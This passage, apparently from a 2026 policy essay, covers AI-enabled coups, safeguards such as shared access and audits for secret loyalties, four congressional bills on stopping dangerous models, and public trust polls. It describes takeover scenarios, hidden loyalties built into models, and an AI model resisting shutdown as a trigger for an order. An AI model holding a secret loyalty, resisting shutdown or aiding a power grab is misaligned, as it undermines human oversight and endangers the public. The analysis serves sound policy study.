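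The third is the most relevant to early access. Access could narrow because rising costs, faster progress or government centralisation left only one or two leading projects. It could also narrow within a project, because companies would restrict dangerous abilities to fewer employees and AI would replace many of the researchers who now need access for their work. A chief executive or head of state might still demand unrestricted use.

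In one scenario, a government puts AI development under central control for security reasons. The president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking system while the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks the robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. He wouldn't need to control them all, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

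A coup might be possible without robots. A leader with exclusive access to an excellent political strategist could win elections by large margins, find legal ways to weaken the courts and prosecute opponents selectively, and each step might look like aggressive but ordinary politics.

### Safeguards against it

The most direct safeguard is to give access to several independent groups. If a company's executives, its auditors, several agencies and some legislators can all use the same system, each can notice what the others are doing and get equally good advice on how to stop it. Early access for officials therefore makes a coup by a chief executive less likely, but it makes a coup by officials more likely if they become the only ones with access, for example because the White House keeps an AGI from everyone else indefinitely.

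Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want rules on government use. They say officials shouldn't use AI for partisan purposes, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The armed forces should buy from several providers, so that a secret loyalty built into one company's AI couldn't end up in all their weapons. The AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty.

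Audits would check for such loyalties. Auditors would need to see the inside of the model, its training data and preferably the code and records of how the company built it, because a disloyal system could pass an ordinary test. Davidson and his co-authors also recommend protecting models from theft and tampering by insiders, including senior executives. They advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

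Some of this conflicts with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and with the D.C. Circuit's ruling that trained refusals count as manipulation. A coup isn't a lawful use, so a developer could still defend a model that refused to help with one. But the dangerous orders would probably come with a legal justification, and a developer might hesitate to train a model to question that justification.

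### Objections to the coup argument

One objection is that nobody has a big enough lead. Several American companies have similar models, and the best Chinese ones aren't far behind. A president who used one system to plan a takeover would face opponents with systems nearly as good. This is a good reason to think the danger is low now, but it becomes weaker if AI starts to speed up its own development, since a company a few months ahead might then have a far more capable system. Davidson and his co-authors think the risk is much higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several.

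People may also resist a coup more effectively than the scenarios suggest. Armies are cautious about new weapons, courts can rule against a president, and engineers can expose a plot. The authors accept that armies will test autonomous systems carefully, but expect a war or an arms race to rush the testing. Their scenarios also involve several things going wrong together, each of which may be unlikely, so they show how a coup could happen but don't establish how probable it is.

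Sharing access is also dangerous, because the system that lets a legislator check the president could help a terrorist, or a foreign spy on the legislator's staff. Unauthorised users got into Mythos even when only a small group was supposed to have it. Davidson and his co-authors would therefore give wide access to general reasoning and strategy abilities, but let only closely monitored people use the strongest hacking abilities. These abilities may be hard to separate in an AGI that is good at everything.

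A determined leader could remove the safeguards before seizing power. The paper replies that a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself, and that many people would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity appeared. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the first reply look optimistic, because a government can punish a supplier for refusing to change its terms, then buy from another. The second reply is stronger, because a safeguard that only slows a leader down still gives other people time to notice.

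### Four bills before Congress

Congress could make officials more accountable by specifying in law who may stop a model and on what grounds. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They are the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let officials order a shutdown.

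Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, summarised the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November but hadn't released its text by 26 November, so the table describes the July version. A dash marks points that Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover.

| Bill | Who decides | Standard | Who is told | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Congress receives every emergency order; the public gets redacted safety reports | An administrative hearing, then federal courts |
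| MONITOR Act | A Commerce regulator, with independent verifiers | Approval before release | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary, with government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, or an unacceptable danger | Sponsors promise incident reports and more transparency | Sponsors promise due process |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident such as a model resisting shutdown, or causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Congress, and affected users where practicable | The secretary reconsiders, then the D.C. Circuit |

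The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed protection against misuse by officials. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could get a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

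If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic might have had a chance to fix Fable's safeguards before losing the model, unless Lutnick decided the danger was too immediate. The company could also have challenged the order at a hearing. Federal officials could have restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill. Lutnick could perhaps have avoided this limit by citing foreign military intelligence instead, as he did in his actual letter.

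The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives companies less protection. The homeland security secretary would act through the head of CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the order would stand, and the company could then go to the D.C. Circuit. The text sets no expiry date for an order and no deadline for the report to Congress.

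Officials could use the Kill Switch Act only after an incident, not because a model looked dangerous in a test. That makes abuse harder, but it might also make the power useless against an AGI whose first incident was a disaster. An AGI that a company kept to itself might not be covered, because the bill applies to systems offered to outsiders that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, though the secretary could update these definitions by rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raised a similar doubt about the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

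The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most say over a company's internal decisions. Government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external use, and CAISI could require human oversight of AI research and limits on how fast abilities grew. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Officials would then have a role in the decisions about internal use that they mostly stayed out of in 2026. But most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until July 2028. The commerce secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, so officials could stop models well before the standards for judging them were in force.

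The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company would at least know it needed approval, and Congress would have voted for the requirement. Whether the public could check the regulator would depend on the rules for disclosure and appeal.

All of these proposals need enough competent staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill would have one office write rules, license auditors, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders. CAISI's current budget would not pay for many evaluators inside the largest AI companies. An office that can't check a company's claims may have to accept them, or may refuse approval because refusing is safer for the official.

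In each of these bills, the executive branch makes the decisions and others check them. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override restrictions on a model. Under the Constitution, Congress usually has to pass a law to cancel an executive decision, and the president can veto that law. In practice, an override would need either the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote in each house.

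Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would give Congress a much larger role. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which would require any AI company worth at least $1 billion to get approval from Congress to operate and to renew it every ten years. Voters could see how their representatives had voted. But these votes would not cover a company's day-to-day decisions about using an AGI, and the company would have a strong reason to spend money on legislators' campaigns.

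### Where the bills stand and what the new Congress plans

None of the four bills was law on 4 December 2026. Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan then changed the bill so that it would replace only weaker state laws, and by early December Obernolte hadn't formally joined the new version. Citing Politico, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would also add disclosure and audits for companies that use AI to build better AI.

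Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer wrote the SAFE AI Act with Republican Celeste Maloy, and it is still a discussion draft. Beyer said in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that they were still asking experts for advice on the text. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the Kill Switch Act in July with Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take over on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, it could get another chance, because Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat.

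Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. They have promised hearings and subpoenas on AI companies' safety incidents, surveillance with AI and the administration's decisions on chip exports. Much of their attention is on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. That focus could improve oversight of the Commerce Department generally, or it could take up time that committees might have spent on the August framework.

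Congress could subpoena the framework and the partner list without passing a new law, though the White House might resist in court. This is probably the quickest way for anyone outside the executive branch to check officials' role in releases. Members could read the sensitive parts in private and still tell the public whether the rules were fair.

Democrats haven't agreed on who would do this. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report. Without a panel, separate committees might oversee Commerce's orders, the NSA and the Pentagon, with none seeing the whole process. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that would help Congress respond quickly to AI incidents, but a caucus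 can't issue subpoenas.

Passing a law will be harder than holding hearings. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and if he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The proposals that limit officials may be especially hard to pass, since the president would have to sign limits on his own freedom to act. Congress could attach smaller rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which presidents find harder to veto.

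### Whom the public trusts

Americans want more regulation of AI, but that doesn't mean they trust the people who would regulate it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 65% of respondents to an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in a November NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That question combined two issues, so the result would include voters who were angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills but had never heard of Mythos. Neither source gives the full question wording or the sample size.

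In an earlier survey, from August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults more directly how much they trusted the government to regulate AI effectively and companies to develop and use it responsibly. Of these, 62% had little or no confidence in the government, and 59% had little or none in the companies. The difference is too small to suggest a clear preference, and the survey was done before the public knew of any dispute over Mythos, Fable or Claude.

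The public may want limits on companies but not want to hand the decisions to officials who have no limits of their own. These results are consistent with that but don't prove it, because none of the three surveys made people choose. It would be better to ask people who should make a particular decision, such as whether to release a model that can break into banks, with the company, the president, an independent regulator and Congress as the options. People might well answer differently if asked about how the army uses the same model.
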